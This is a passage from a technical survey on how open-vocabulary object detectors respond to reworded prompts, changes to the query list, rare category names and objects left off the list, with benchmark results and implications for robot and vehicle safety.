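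For a hazard, it is usually safer to compute the relation from boxes, depth or tracks when they can express it. Often the condition is unnecessary. A robot that slows down for every person doesn't need to know who is wearing a helmet. Some conditions, such as "person looking at a phone", have no simple geometric test, so a direct prompt or a specially trained classifier may be the only option. The system can then use the result to add caution, for example by leaving more room, but it should never leave less room because it failed to detect a phone.

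## Rewording the prompt and changing the list around it

An engineer may write "person" in one version of a query list and "human" in the next and expect the same detections. In Thakur and Singhal's food-truck picture, OWL-ViT scores the same box 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a threshold of 0.10 keeps the box under the first word and drops it under the second. In a fusion-based detector, the result for "person" can also change when someone adds "hat" to the list. Two studies from November 2026 measured the size of these effects.

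### Comparing prompts that mean the same thing

Thakur and Singhal built a benchmark, LexiDet-OVD, in which they changed only the prompt and kept the image, labels, model and threshold fixed. They chose 30 classes from COCO, with 800 test images and 4,136 labelled objects, and 30 from LVIS, eight of them rare, with 1,000 images and 3,897 objects. They tested four detectors with one prompt at a time, using only images that contained the prompted object.

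The prompts fall into three groups. Equivalent prompts name the same category ("bicycle", "bike", "bicycles", "a photo of a bicycle"), conditional prompts add a requirement ("small bicycle"), and broad prompts widen the category ("vehicle"). The researchers assigned each phrase to a group using fixed rules and WordNet, a lexical database, before running any detector, so they could not pick phrases that made the results look dramatic. Each COCO class has about six equivalent prompts on average, and each LVIS class has four.

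The benchmark measures AP50 separately for each equivalent prompt of a class. The mean score is the average of these results, and the worst and best scores are the lowest and the highest. The prompt gap for a class $c$ is the distance between the two extremes, where $p$ runs over the equivalent prompts:

$$\text{gap}(c) = \max_{p}\,\text{AP50}(c, p) - \min_{p}\,\text{AP50}(c, p)$$

The best score is out of reach in practice, because finding that prompt takes the test labels. Averaged over the 30 classes and put on a scale from 0 to 100, the results are:

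| Dataset | Detector | Mean | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 23.4 |
| COCO | OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 47.9 | 67.7 | 19.8 |
| COCO | OWLv2 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 5.3 |
| COCO | YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 6.6 |
| LVIS | Grounding DINO | 51.6 | 35.0 | 64.9 | 29.9 |
| LVIS | OWL-ViT | 39.8 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 12.2 |
| LVIS | OWLv2 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 5.1 |
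| LVIS | YOLO-World-v2 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 13.0 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 have almost the same mean AP on COCO, but one's gap is more than three times the other's. An evaluation that reported only mean AP would not show this difference.

The gap compares extremes, so a single bad phrase can determine it, and it tends to grow with the number of phrases. Thakur and Singhal therefore also measured the average difference between two equivalent prompts drawn at random for each class. It was 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS for Grounding DINO, and 1.9 and 2.7 for OWLv2. These smaller differences are a better guide to what a team risks when it swaps one word for another.

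Averages over 30 classes also hide large gaps for the classes that matter most on a road. Grounding DINO's five largest gaps on COCO are for traffic lights (48.8 points), cars (47.4), sheep (44.4), people (38.4) and cows (37.0). The result for people comes from 481 images containing 1,952 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OWLv2, the steadiest of the four, still has a gap of 20.0 points for traffic lights. YOLO-World-v2 has the largest gap of all, 73.3 points for stepladders on LVIS, but only five images contain a stepladder, and the 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 100.

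A different wording can also move or resize a box. In one photograph, OWL-ViT finds a partly hidden bed with each of two equivalent prompts, and both boxes overlap the labelled bed enough to count as correct. But the IoU between the two boxes is only 0.32. A planner that measured free space from such boxes would get a different result for each prompt.

A robot with a fixed prompt is not exposed to this variation while it runs. It matters when somebody chooses the phrase without testing it, edits it later, or lets an operator type it.

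### Which rewordings do the damage

No phrasing is best for every model. On LVIS, adding "a photo of a" to the class name cut Grounding DINO's AP50 from 62.3 to 35.5 but raised OWL-ViT's from 39.5 to 43.9. On COCO, changing the class name from singular to plural lowered OWL-ViT's score from 62.3 to 46.9 and Grounding DINO's by four points.

The way each model reads text probably explains part of this. OWL-ViT turns the whole phrase into one embedding, and "a photo of a kettle" resembles the captions from which such encoders learn. Grounding DINO compares each candidate box with every token and then has to combine the results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SL-Ground*, write this step as

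$$s_{j,k} = \operatorname{Agg}_{\ell \in \mathcal{A}_k} S_{j,\ell}$$

where $S_{j,\ell}$ is the match between candidate $j$ and token $\ell$, the set $\mathcal{A}_k$ holds the tokens of class name $k$, and Agg takes their average or their maximum. Suppose, as an invented example, that a box matches "kettle" at 0.6 and each of the words "a", "photo", "of" and "a" at 0.1. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the four extra words join the prompt. Taking the maximum avoids that loss, but then a framed picture on the wall can score well because it matches "photo".

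Li and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO's token scores with one embedding per class name and kept the rest of its design. On photographs of 189 car models, AP rose from 14.5 to 70.6. Many of the
 names, such as "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV", share most of their words, so the test measures how well the detector tells similar names apart, not how well it handles rewording. Still, the gain suggests that scoring word by word loses much of a phrase's meaning.

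Similar text embeddings do not guarantee that two synonyms are interchangeable. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, tested this on 263 COCO photographs. A closed-set detector boxed the people, and CLIP then picked the one box that best matched each phrase. "A person" and "a human" have a text similarity of 0.94 but led to different boxes in 17 percent of the images. Across all 15 pairs of phrases, text similarity explained about a third of the variation in how often the choices differed. This pipeline must pick exactly one box, so a tiny change in score can flip the choice, whereas a text-prompted detector can return every person above its threshold. The result is still a reason to compare synonyms on images.

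### Broad and conditional prompts

Thakur and Singhal report much lower scores for broad prompts than for equivalent ones. On COCO, OWLv2's mean falls from 78.7 to 29.9, and Grounding DINO's from 75.2 to 56.4. The benchmark scores "vehicle" against the boxes for bicycles alone, so a correct box around a bus counts as a false positive. The drops should therefore not be counted as wording errors. OWLv2's steep fall could mean that it misses bicycles when prompted with "vehicle", or that it finds all the other vehicles too. Because the score doesn't distinguish between these cases, a team that wants to use "vehicle" needs a test in which every kind of vehicle is labeled.

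Conditional prompts have the opposite problem. No label records which bicycles are small, so every bicycle counts as a correct answer to "small bicycle". OWLv2 scores 79.2 on conditional prompts, slightly above its score on equivalent ones. A detector that ignored the word "small" would also score well, so the high score is not evidence that OWLv2 applies the condition.

### Whether the prompts really are equivalent

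The measurement depends on the equivalent prompts meaning the same thing. Two people independently judged all 313 against the class definitions. They agreed on the scope of 70.6 percent, no more than the 70.7 percent expected by chance, given how often each chose each category. The chance figure is high because both chose "equivalent" most of the time, but they mostly doubted different phrases. Both approved 219 prompts outright, and 306 remained after the disagreements were settled.

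Keeping only the 219 undisputed prompts barely changes Grounding DINO's gaps, which become 22.4 on COCO and 26.6 on LVIS. OWL-ViT's gaps shrink from 19.8 to 7.7 on COCO and from 12.2 to 5.1 on LVIS. Using fewer prompts lowers the gap by itself, but plurals seem to account for much of that drop. In the test with two random prompts per class, leaving out plurals cut OWL-ViT's COCO difference from 7.7 to 3.4. Grounding DINO is therefore unstable whether or not plurals are allowed, while the verdict on OWL-ViT depends a good deal on whether "dogs" is a fair way to ask for a dog.

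### Newer models and harder images

LexiDet-OVD tests older detectors, released between 2022 and 2024, on everyday photographs. It does not include SAM 3 or YOLOE. Two other studies indicate what happens outside those limits, though their prompts are not strict equivalents.

Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, tested SAM 3 and three of the older families on finding cowpea flowers and pods in pictures of real fields. SAM 3's AP50, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 3.9 with "a pod" and 42.9 with "a single mottled pea pod, not a leaf, not a stem". OWLv2 went from 0.1 with "a flower" to 35.0 with "a closed bud", so its stability on COCO's familiar classes evidently does not carry over to small, unusual objects. One rewording in the study, dropping the article from "a flower", kept the prompt's meaning but still raised Grounding DINO's score from 4.1 to 16.9.

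The best-scoring prompt can be a bad specification. "A closed bud" was also SAM 3's best single phrase for flowers in real fields, but Lundqvist and colleagues advise against using it because it would also pick out real buds and other small green parts. YOLO-World improved from 29.9 to 37.4 when they added a bouquet emoji to an already long prompt. A reviewer who found that emoji in a hazard list could not tell what it was meant to include or exclude.

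Rewording the prompt also changes confidence scores, so the old confidence threshold may no longer work. Lundqvist and colleagues found that the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms also differed between models, at 0.41 for SAM 3 and 0.10 for OWLv2. A team that changes the phrase or the model therefore needs a new threshold, even if AP has improved.

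In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested five general phrases on 179 photographs from a dataset of small objects left on roads. Each photograph had one labelled object, and the threshold was 0.1. A driving engineer would be likely to choose the word "obstacle", but both Grounding DINO and YOLO-World found more of the objects with "object on the street". Grounding DINO found 162 with that phrase, 118 with "obstacle on the street" and 100 with "something on the street". YOLO-World found 133 with "object on the street" and only 9 with "obstacle on the street".

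### Using several prompts at once

If one phrase may fail, an obvious remedy is to run several and combine the results. Thakur and Singhal tested four ways of doing this without further training. In the one they call Prompt Consensus, the detector runs once per phrase, and a program groups boxes that overlap by an IoU of at least 0.5. Each group $k$ gets the score

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2} m_k + \tfrac{1}{2} u_k$$

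where $m_k$ is the average confidence in the group and $u_k$ is the share of phrases that produced a box there. The program drops groups that fewer than a quarter of the phrases support.

Compared with the average single prompt, this raised Grounding DINO's score by 2.9 points on COCO and 5.0 on LVIS, and OWL-ViT's by 4.4 and 3.4. It changed YOLO-World-v2's score by less than half a point and lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 points on LVIS. None of the four methods was best across all detectors and datasets.

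The average single prompt is a weak baseline, though, because few teams would choose a phrase at random. The plain class name gives Grounding DINO 83.3 on COCO and 62.3 on LVIS, compared with 79.9 and 57.5 for the best of the four combinations. The plain name also beats every combination for OWLv2 and YOLO-World-v2 on both datasets. Only OWL-ViT does better with a combination. COCO's class names are common words that probably appeared many times in these detectors' training data. A standard name is the better starting point where one exists, but a hazard like a dangling wire doesn't have one.

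Adding phrases can lower accuracy because weak ones also affect the result. When Choi and Greer gave OWLv2 more of their machine-written phrases for stop signs, AP fell from 0.38 with the top phrase to 0.31 with three and 0.18 with five. In Deka and colleagues' experiment, averaging the scores of six phrases often moved the choice to a nondescript region that matched all of them moderately well. The six included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", so this was a harsher test than averaging true synonyms. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a method for labelling every pixel with SAM 3, combines synonyms using a formula that can give the best match more weight, which limits the influence of a poor one.

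### Why a second prompt rescues so few objects

Using several prompts would add a lot of protection if each missed different objects. Thakur and Singhal's figures allow a rough check of whether they do. On COCO, OWL-ViT detects an average of 86.52 percent of labelled objects with an equivalent prompt and misses 13.48 percent. Two prompts both find or both miss an object 99.23 percent of the time, and exactly one of them misses it the other 0.77 percent.

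Let $m$ be the average miss rate, $a$ the agreement rate and $J$ the share of objects that both prompts miss. Each prompt's misses consist of the joint misses and, on average, half of the disagreements. Therefore

$$J = m - \frac{1-a}{2} = 0.1348 - \frac{0.0077}{2} \approx 0.131$$

If the two prompts missed objects independently, the joint miss rate would be $m^2$, or about 1.8 percent. The estimated rate is 13.1 percent, roughly seven times higher. Of every thousand objects, the second prompt finds about four that the first missed.

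This is an approximation from averages over 30 classes. Some classes are harder than others, so even independent misses within each class would give a joint rate somewhat above 1.8 percent. The benchmark also counted boxes with scores as low as 0.001. At a practical threshold, results differ more often between prompts, as they did at the food truck, and a second phrase would recover more missed objects. The other detectors show the same pattern less strongly. By the same calculation, Grounding DINO misses 6.1 percent of COCO objects with one prompt and about 4.3 percent with two, compared with 0.4 percent if the misses were independent.

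Shared misses are to be expected, since both prompts use the same pixels and the same network. If an object is tiny, dark or mostly hidden, a synonym adds no information about it. In OWL-ViT the candidate boxes don't depend on the words, so a synonym can only rescore a box that already exists. A safety argument therefore can't treat two prompts as two independent detectors. Adding phrases also takes more computation, since Thakur and Singhal needed one detector pass for each phrase.

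### Adding a hierarchy of categories

Another remedy changes the embedding used for each name and needs only one pass. *SHiNe* (Liu, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) looks up broader and narrower categories for each name and writes sentences that link them, for example that a wooden baseball bat is a baseball bat, which is a bat, which is sports equipment. It then averages the embeddings of these sentences and uses the average in place of the name's own embedding. The method raised AP50 by up to 31.9 points on datasets whose labels range from exact species to whole branches of the animal kingdom.

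On LexiDet-OVD's LVIS images, SHiNe's benefit was smaller and of a different kind. It left the accuracy of Detic, an older detector, almost unchanged (60.3, against 60.5 without it), but narrowed the gap across four wordings per class from 8.3 to 6.7 points. Thakur and Singhal found hierarchy information for only eight of the 30 classes, and all the improvement came from those eight. Their gap shrank by 6.3 points on average, with a wide 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 14.2. Where a hierarchy is available, it seems to make results less sensitive to wording, but it doesn't generally raise accuracy on everyday names like those in LVIS.

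### Changing the other names in the list

So far each prompt ran alone, but a deployed detector usually has a whole list. In a fusion-based model, the names on that list can affect each other through the image features, despite the attention blocking that Liu and colleagues built into Grounding DINO. According to *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (2021), which introduced GLIP, a list that exceeds the text encoder's limit has to be split into several texts. Adding one hazard near the top of such a list could then move other names into a different text, with different neighbours.

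In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of neighbouring prompt entries in a realistic setting. In their scenario, a small drone flies under the trees to look for a missing hiker, and the operator decides during the search whether to prompt for the person alone or also for belongings that might be clues. The test set has 14,980 forest images with 20,895 labelled people, along with clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags lying on the ground. The researchers photographed the belongings with a handheld camera at about the height of such a drone. They did not test the detectors in a real search.

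With "person" as the only prompt, Grounding DINO's AP for people was 56.5, where AP is averaged over several overlap thresholds, including stricter ones. Adding "clothes" raised it to 58.7, while adding "hat" lowered it to 55.5 and adding "bag" lowered it to 55.2. GLIP's AP rose with every addition, from 48.6 with "person" alone to 57.5 with "hat" and 55.8 with "bag". For OmDet-Turbo, a third fusion-based detector, adding "hat" lowered AP by 1.8 points and adding "bag" barely changed it. OWLv2's AP was 58.0 with every list, as expected, because it scores each phrase separately.

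Similar AP can conceal changes in which people the detector finds, so Kim and colleagues also followed each labelled person from one list to the next. They took "person" alone as the reference and defined three rates:

- A detection is lost if the detector finds the person with the reference prompt but not with the longer list. The rate is a share of the people found with the reference prompt.
- A detection is recovered if only the longer list finds the person. The rate is a share of the people whom the reference prompt missed.
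- A detection is reassigned if the "person" box disappears but a belongings box still covers the place. The rate is a share of all labelled people.

The table gives the averages over six longer lists, in percent, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on forest images.

| Detector | Lost | Recovered | Reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.13 | 13.4 → 19.8 | 0.020 → 0.003 |
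| GLIP | 0.36 → 0.02 | 55.4 → 78.5 | 0.076 → 0.006 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 0.82 → 0.50 | 20.9 → 18.7 | 0.227 → 0.105 |
| OWLv2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Losses are small, and the recovery rates look impressive partly because the reference prompt missed few people, about 2 percent for Grounding DINO. With all five belongings on the list, the published percentages imply that Grounding DINO lost about 184 people and recovered 67, so it found 117 fewer. Its AP still rose from 56.5 to 57.8, so a search team that chose its list by AP would have picked the one that found fewer people.

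These rates count a person as found if any matching box exists, however low its score. A real alert system needs a score threshold, and detectors lose more detections as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, OmDet-Turbo lost 11 percent of its reference detections on average before fine-tuning, and 36 percent with the worst list. Grounding DINO lost 3.3 percent on average. After fine-tuning, no detector lost more than 2.3 percent with any list. The list also affected how often the fusion-based detectors reported a person where there was none.

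Fine-tuning made the detectors more consistent about people they already found, but it made them depend on the list used in training, which always named the person and all five belongings. After fine-tuning, GLIP's AP for clothes was 70.3 with the full list and 22.1 with "clothes" alone. Its AP for people was 50.2 with the person named alone and at least 66.9 with any other name added. With this model, an operator who shortened the list to concentrate on the missing person would get worse results for that person.

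### Renaming the target before and after fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues also kept the full list, replaced only the word "person", and scored the new names against the same labelled people. "Hiker" is normally narrower than "person", but in this search both would refer to the same target. The table shows AP before and after fine-tuning.

| Detector | "person" | "hiker" | "missing person" |
|---|---|---|---|
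| Grounding DINO | 57.8 → 64.3 | 58.6 → 62.0 | 53.7 → 39.3 |
| GLIP | 56.8 → 67.9 | 22.2 → 20.7 | 56.0 → 64.8 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3 → 55.3 | 52.6 → 52.3 | 51.6 → 56.4 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 → 59.0 | 56.5 → 44.7 | 55.7 → 57.6 |

Before fine-tuning, only GLIP did badly on "hiker". Fine-tuning improved every detector's results for "person" but made the results for some other names much worse. Grounding DINO lost 14 points on "missing person", and OWLv2 lost 12 on "hiker", though OWLv2's three training runs varied by several points. OWLv2's results therefore depend on the name itself, though not on the rest of the list.

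Even in the worst cases, the detector still proposes boxes around most of the people. Fine-tuned Grounding DINO has an average recall of 76.5 for "missing person", close to its 78.1 for "person", but its AP is 25 points lower. It no longer reliably ranks the correct boxes above the wrong ones, so a threshold chosen for "person" would discard many correct boxes or let through many false alarms.

For a car or a factory robot, the team can fix the name and the list and test them together. Search and rescue is harder because the operator composes the query under pressure. Lin, Xiu and Gorlatova (2026), in *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection*, imitated such users by having a language model describe objects in 264 augmented-reality images. Grounding DINO and YOLOE handled brief and ordinary descriptions well but did worse with indirect ones, such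 as a remark about being thirsty that was meant to find a water bottle. Using a language model to turn the remark into a plain noun phrase helped considerably. The rewriting model also takes the image as input, so its phrase can change from one frame to the next. A rescue team would therefore probably be safer with a menu of tested queries.

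## Names the model barely knows and objects nobody named

A list of tested queries covers only the objects somebody thought to include, and it works only if the detector has learned what each named object looks like. Suppose a warehouse robot runs into a wheel chock. If "wheel chock" was in the list, the name may have appeared too rarely in training for the model to recognise the object. If no phrase in the list covered it, the detector never compared the chock with a suitable name. Research papers often describe both problems as "unseen categories", but the problems need different fixes. Adding the phrase corrects the omission, but the detector may still miss the chock if the name was too rare in its training data.

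### What "unseen" means in a benchmark

*Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) follows the usual protocol of dividing a dataset's categories into "base" and "novel", training on boxes for the base categories only, and testing on both. This split gives 48 base and 17 novel categories in COCO, and 866 base and 337 novel categories in LVIS, where the novel categories are the rare ones.

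A "novel" category is one for which the detector had no bounding boxes in training. Its text encoder may still have been trained on many captions containing the name, since COCO's categories are all everyday objects that often appear in web captions. The missing boxes do reduce accuracy. OVR-CNN, an early open-vocabulary detector, has an AP of 46.0 on COCO's base categories and 22.8 on the novel ones. But a good score on the novel categories is no evidence that a detector will recognise an object whose name hardly appears on the web.

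LVIS comes closer to testing how detectors handle names they barely know. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports several detectors' average precision (AP) on LVIS by how common the category is. The small version of Grounding DINO scores 32.7 on frequent categories, 23.3 on common ones and 18.1 on rare ones. The largest YOLO-World scores 39.0, 33.9 and 26.4. LVIS bases rarity on how many of its own photographs contain the category, so these results are only weak evidence of what happens when a name is rare in the model's training data.

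### How often a name occurs in training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five large collections of captioned training images. They counted a concept as present only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the object in the picture. Both conditions matter because captions and pictures often don't match. For example, a photograph of a stroller captioned "Sunday in the park" does little to teach a model the word "stroller".

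The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching image-caption pairs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the model and the task. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 10 percentage points and that a model with 1,000 training pairs for a concept recognises it 30 percent of the time. The model would need 10,000 pairs to reach 40 percent and a million to reach 60 percent. Collecting somewhat more web data would therefore do little to improve recognition of a rare hazard.

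Udandarao and colleagues tested whether common concepts do well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, retrained, and found the same trend. It also held when they used only synthetic images and captions. They tested image classification, retrieval and generation, but not detection. The result still bears on detectors that take their text encoder from CLIP. Grounding DINO uses a text encoder trained on text alone, so it has to learn what named objects look like from its own detection and caption data, which is a much smaller collection.

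Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, improved the counting by including synonyms. A language model listed other names for each concept, a text search found captions that contained any of them, and a second language model removed captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". CLIP correctly classifies 60 to 80 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, but its accuracy is below 10 percent for more than ten of those classes. One is the night snake, which is also among the rarest ImageNet classes in the captions. Rarity may not be the only reason, since a night snake also looks much like other snakes.

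Collecting data more evenly helps less than one might expect. MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type, was built by searching for 500,000 phrases and keeping at most 20,000 images for each. According to Parashar and colleagues, more than half of the phrases still had fewer than 50 images, because the web has few pictures of those things.

A safety team could do a similar count for its own hazard list. The captions of LAION-400M are about 60 gigabytes without the images, and searching a larger collection for ImageNet's 1,000 concepts took five hours. CLIP's training data is private, but the model's accuracy also follows the LAION counts, so a low count is a useful warning even for models trained on other data. A high count doesn't show that the detector will find the object at night or when it is half hidden.

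### Replacing a rare name

The simplest fix is to use a more common name for the same thing. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym in the captions. "Cash machine", for example, became "ATM", which is about ten times as frequent in LAION. Across nine image-classification datasets, this outperformed both prompts written by people and prompts with descriptions added by a language model.

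Some synonyms are broader than the original class. The language model's synonyms for "tiger" included "big cat", which CLIP could confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". The researchers therefore kept a synonym only if its text embedding was closer to its own class name than to any other class name. This check depends on which other names are in the list. A robot's hazard list might contain no other name close to "big cat", and the check would then accept it. Someone who knows what the hazard includes still has to review the proposed synonyms.

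A description can help when an object has no common name, as it did for the nuImages class "pushable-pullable", a term that almost nobody uses in captions. Example images avoid the need for a name, but they too are less reliable for rare objects. *OPUS* (2026), a detector that accepts text, example images or both, represents a category by combining the embeddings of several examples. Rare categories have fewer and more varied examples, which makes the combined embedding less reliable. Their text embeddings are also less reliable. One change to the network improved results with text prompts but temporarily worsened results with combined examples, especially for rare categories.

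With enough labelled images, a team can replace the name with a trained embedding. Li and colleagues did this for nuScenes, starting from the embedding of each class name and adjusting it to improve detection while leaving the rest of YOLO-World unchanged. Mean AP over all the classes in their benchmark rose from 13.4 to 24.2, and performance on LVIS stayed the same. As with SAM 3's gains from extra training, part of this improvement probably comes from adapting to the dataset rather than from repairing weak names. The adjusted embedding also no longer corresponds to any phrase a reviewer could read.

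### Rare classes on the road

Driving datasets contain few examples of some of the classes that matter most, such as children, strollers, emergency vehicles and debris (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026, *SemLT3D*). The usual nuScenes evaluation merges children, police officers, construction workers and strollers into one "pedestrian" class, so a detector can do well on it while missing most strollers. Frequency can also vary greatly within one type of vehicle. Li and colleagues count 8,361 annotations for rigid buses in nuScenes and 265 for articulated ones.

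Debris is also hard to detect because in nuScenes it can mean a rubbish container, a ladder or fallen cargo, and these have no common appearance for one embedding to represent. Police officers in reflective vests are hard to identify because they look like construction workers. More training pictures would help with both problems, but a team could also split "debris" into several prompts, such as "ladder" and "cardboard box", that each name something with a recognisable shape.

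Vo and colleagues tried to improve a camera-only 3D detector with fixed classes by using knowledge from CLIP. They used the embeddings of class names to send similar classes through the same part of the network, and trained the detector to match CLIP's output for cropped objects. Across 18 nuScenes classes, including the rare ones, mean AP rose modestly, from 27.0 to 29.6 with a small image encoder and by about one point with a larger one.

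In Li and colleagues' nuScenes benchmark, YOLO-World prompted with class names alone had a mean AP of 21.8 for the vehicle classes but 5.1 for the next group added, which begins to include various kinds of pedestrian and other road users. Adjusting the embeddings raised the second figure to 15.5. Madan and colleagues' results for strollers are similarly low. None of these figures measures the share of strollers that a car would miss at a fixed threshold.

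### Why a finite list makes the detector closed again

Even a model that had learned every name in the dictionary would still need somebody to type the right ones. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that open-vocabulary models are therefore closed-set models in use. Before these models, the finite set was the list of training classes. Now it is the query list. For each candidate region with embedding $f$, the detector chooses the best match among the listed prompts:

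$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q \in Q} \cos(f, t_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the query list and $t_q$ is the embedding of prompt $q$. If the object's true name is not in $Q$, the detector can't return that name, however often the object appeared in the training data. The best it can do is give every listed name a low score.

To test whether detectors do this, Miller and colleagues ran seven of them twice on 4,952 COCO images. The first run used all 80 class names and supplied the correct detections. In the second run, they removed the names of the objects in each image. For a photograph of a dog on a couch, the list contained every name except "dog" and "couch". Every box in the second run was therefore an error, except in occasional cases where the image was mislabeled. They then checked whether a confidence threshold could separate the correct detections from the errors.

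A threshold could not separate correct boxes from errors well. When it was set to keep 95 percent of the correct detections, only 5.9 to 21.9 percent of the remaining boxes were correct, depending on the detector. When it was strict enough to make 95 percent of the boxes correct, the detectors kept fewer than half of the correct detections.

The raw number of errors is less informative. Two detectors produced exactly 1,485,600 errors, or 300 per image, and two others produced exactly 495,200, or 100 per image. These per-image counts look like the maximum number of boxes each program returns when no threshold is set. The second run is also an extreme case, because a real query list usually covers much of what is in view, and all seven detectors are from older families. Still, the experiment shows that a low score can't be relied on to reveal that an object is missing from the list. Ordinary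 accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector separates correct detections from errors. ViLD had the highest mean AP of the seven and was the worst at this.

### Longer lists and negative queries

Adding many more names to the prompt may not fix the problems of a short list. Miller and colleagues tested longer lists on image classifiers, not detectors, by adding names that were related to ImageNet's classes but didn't overlap with them. As the list grew, the classifiers misclassified more images from the original classes and became worse at separating known objects from unknown ones.

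Detectors could have a similar problem, since every added phrase is another chance of a false match. If each phrase for an absent object independently caused a false alarm in one frame out of a thousand, 500 such phrases would produce at least one false alarm in about 39 percent of frames. The team could raise the threshold to prevent this, but would then lose some real detections. A dictionary also contains thousands of rare names, so some of the added phrases would give little protection.

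Another approach adds queries that stand for "none of these". If a region matches one of these negative queries better than any real prompt, the system rejects it. Many detectors already include one, often an all-zero embedding. Miller and colleagues added more in two forms, random embeddings and invented words such as "braxl". The table shows some results with and without the extra queries.

| Detector | Negative queries added | Errors | Correct detections | Mean AP |
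|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | 100 invented words | 1,485,600 → 239,118 | 15,818 → 13,433 | 43.0 → 40.1 |
| Detic | 100 invented words | 495,200 → 265,373 | 14,670 → 14,287 | 39.1 → 38.8 |
| Detic | 5 random embeddings | 495,200 → 6,346 | 14,670 → 10,070 | 39.1 → 30.6 |
| Detic | 100 random embeddings | 495,200 → 0 | 14,670 → 371 | 39.1 → 0.7 |
| ViLD | 100 invented words | 1,485,600 → 1,088,725 | 16,011 → 15,772 | 46.4 → 47.3 |

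OV-DETR benefited most clearly from negative queries. Detic with 100 random embeddings made no errors, but only because it rejected nearly everything. ViLD made fewer errors, but those that remained were harder to separate from correct detections than before. The researchers could not link these differences to the detectors' designs, so a team would have to test negative queries on its own model.

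Rejecting an unlisted object also isn't enough to protect a vehicle. It stops the detector from labeling a mattress as a car, but if the program then deletes the box, the planner gets no record of the mattress. A hazard detector should pass the rejected region to the planner as "unknown object", but negative queries don't distinguish such a region from ordinary background.

### Near objects get the wrong name and far ones disappear

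A detector's response to an unlisted object depends on how similar the object is to something in the list. An early version of Li and colleagues' paper (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using YOLO-World, prompted with the class names of PASCAL VOC, a small dataset of common objects. The detector labelled teddy bears as one of the listed classes and ignored plates. Researchers call these cases "near" and "far" respectively, referring to similarity in appearance and meaning rather than distance from the camera.

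The scoring formula from the first section shows why. This example uses the same invented settings, $a = 20$ and $b = -6$, with a threshold of 0.3 and a list containing "car", "pedestrian", "barrier" and "dog". A deer on the road might have a similarity of 0.27 to "dog", which gives a score of 0.35, so the system reports a dog. A mattress might have a similarity of 0.15 to "barrier", its closest match, which gives a score of 0.05, so the system discards it.

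Giving an object the wrong name is often less dangerous than missing it, because the planner still receives a detection. A wrong name can still do harm if the planner treats the two things differently, for instance by predicting that a deer will move like a dog. The worst case arises when the list includes something harmless. If a designer adds "plastic bag" so that the car won't brake for one, a pale rock may score well enough under that name for the car to drive into it. Designers should therefore test each harmless name in the list with hazards that resemble it.

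Li and colleagues measured what share of unlisted objects a detector could find on nuScenes. In the first stage they listed only vehicles, so the unlisted objects included people. They added pedestrians and other road users to the list later. Given the vehicle names and the catch-all prompt "object", YOLO-World found 2.1 percent of the unlisted objects in the first stage. It found 3.2 percent in the next. On a benchmark built from COCO and PASCAL VOC, it found 16.6 and 16.1 percent.

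Their own method makes two changes. To find far objects, it moves the embedding of "object" away from the things already listed:

$$w_U = w_0 - \alpha \frac{\bar{w}}{\lVert \bar{w} \rVert}$$

Here $w_0$ is the embedding of "object", $\bar{w}$ is the average embedding of the listed classes, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the shift. Without the shift, the prompt "object" mostly produces second boxes on cars the detector has already found. To catch near objects, the method trains a small extra network for each listed class to check whether a region looks like that class. If a region fails the check for every class, the system relabels it "unknown".

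Together, the changes raised the share of unlisted objects found on nuScenes to 45.5 percent in the first stage and 40.8 percent in the second. The number of unlisted objects given a listed name fell from 12,316 to 1,724 in the first stage. Adjusting the embeddings without the extra networks raised the share found to 24.5 percent but increased the number of wrong names to 18,241. The method still misses more than half of the unlisted objects. Its benchmark measures how many it finds but not how many false "unknown" boxes it adds, which would also matter if a planner had to stop for each one.

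### Catch-all prompts on road-obstacle benchmarks

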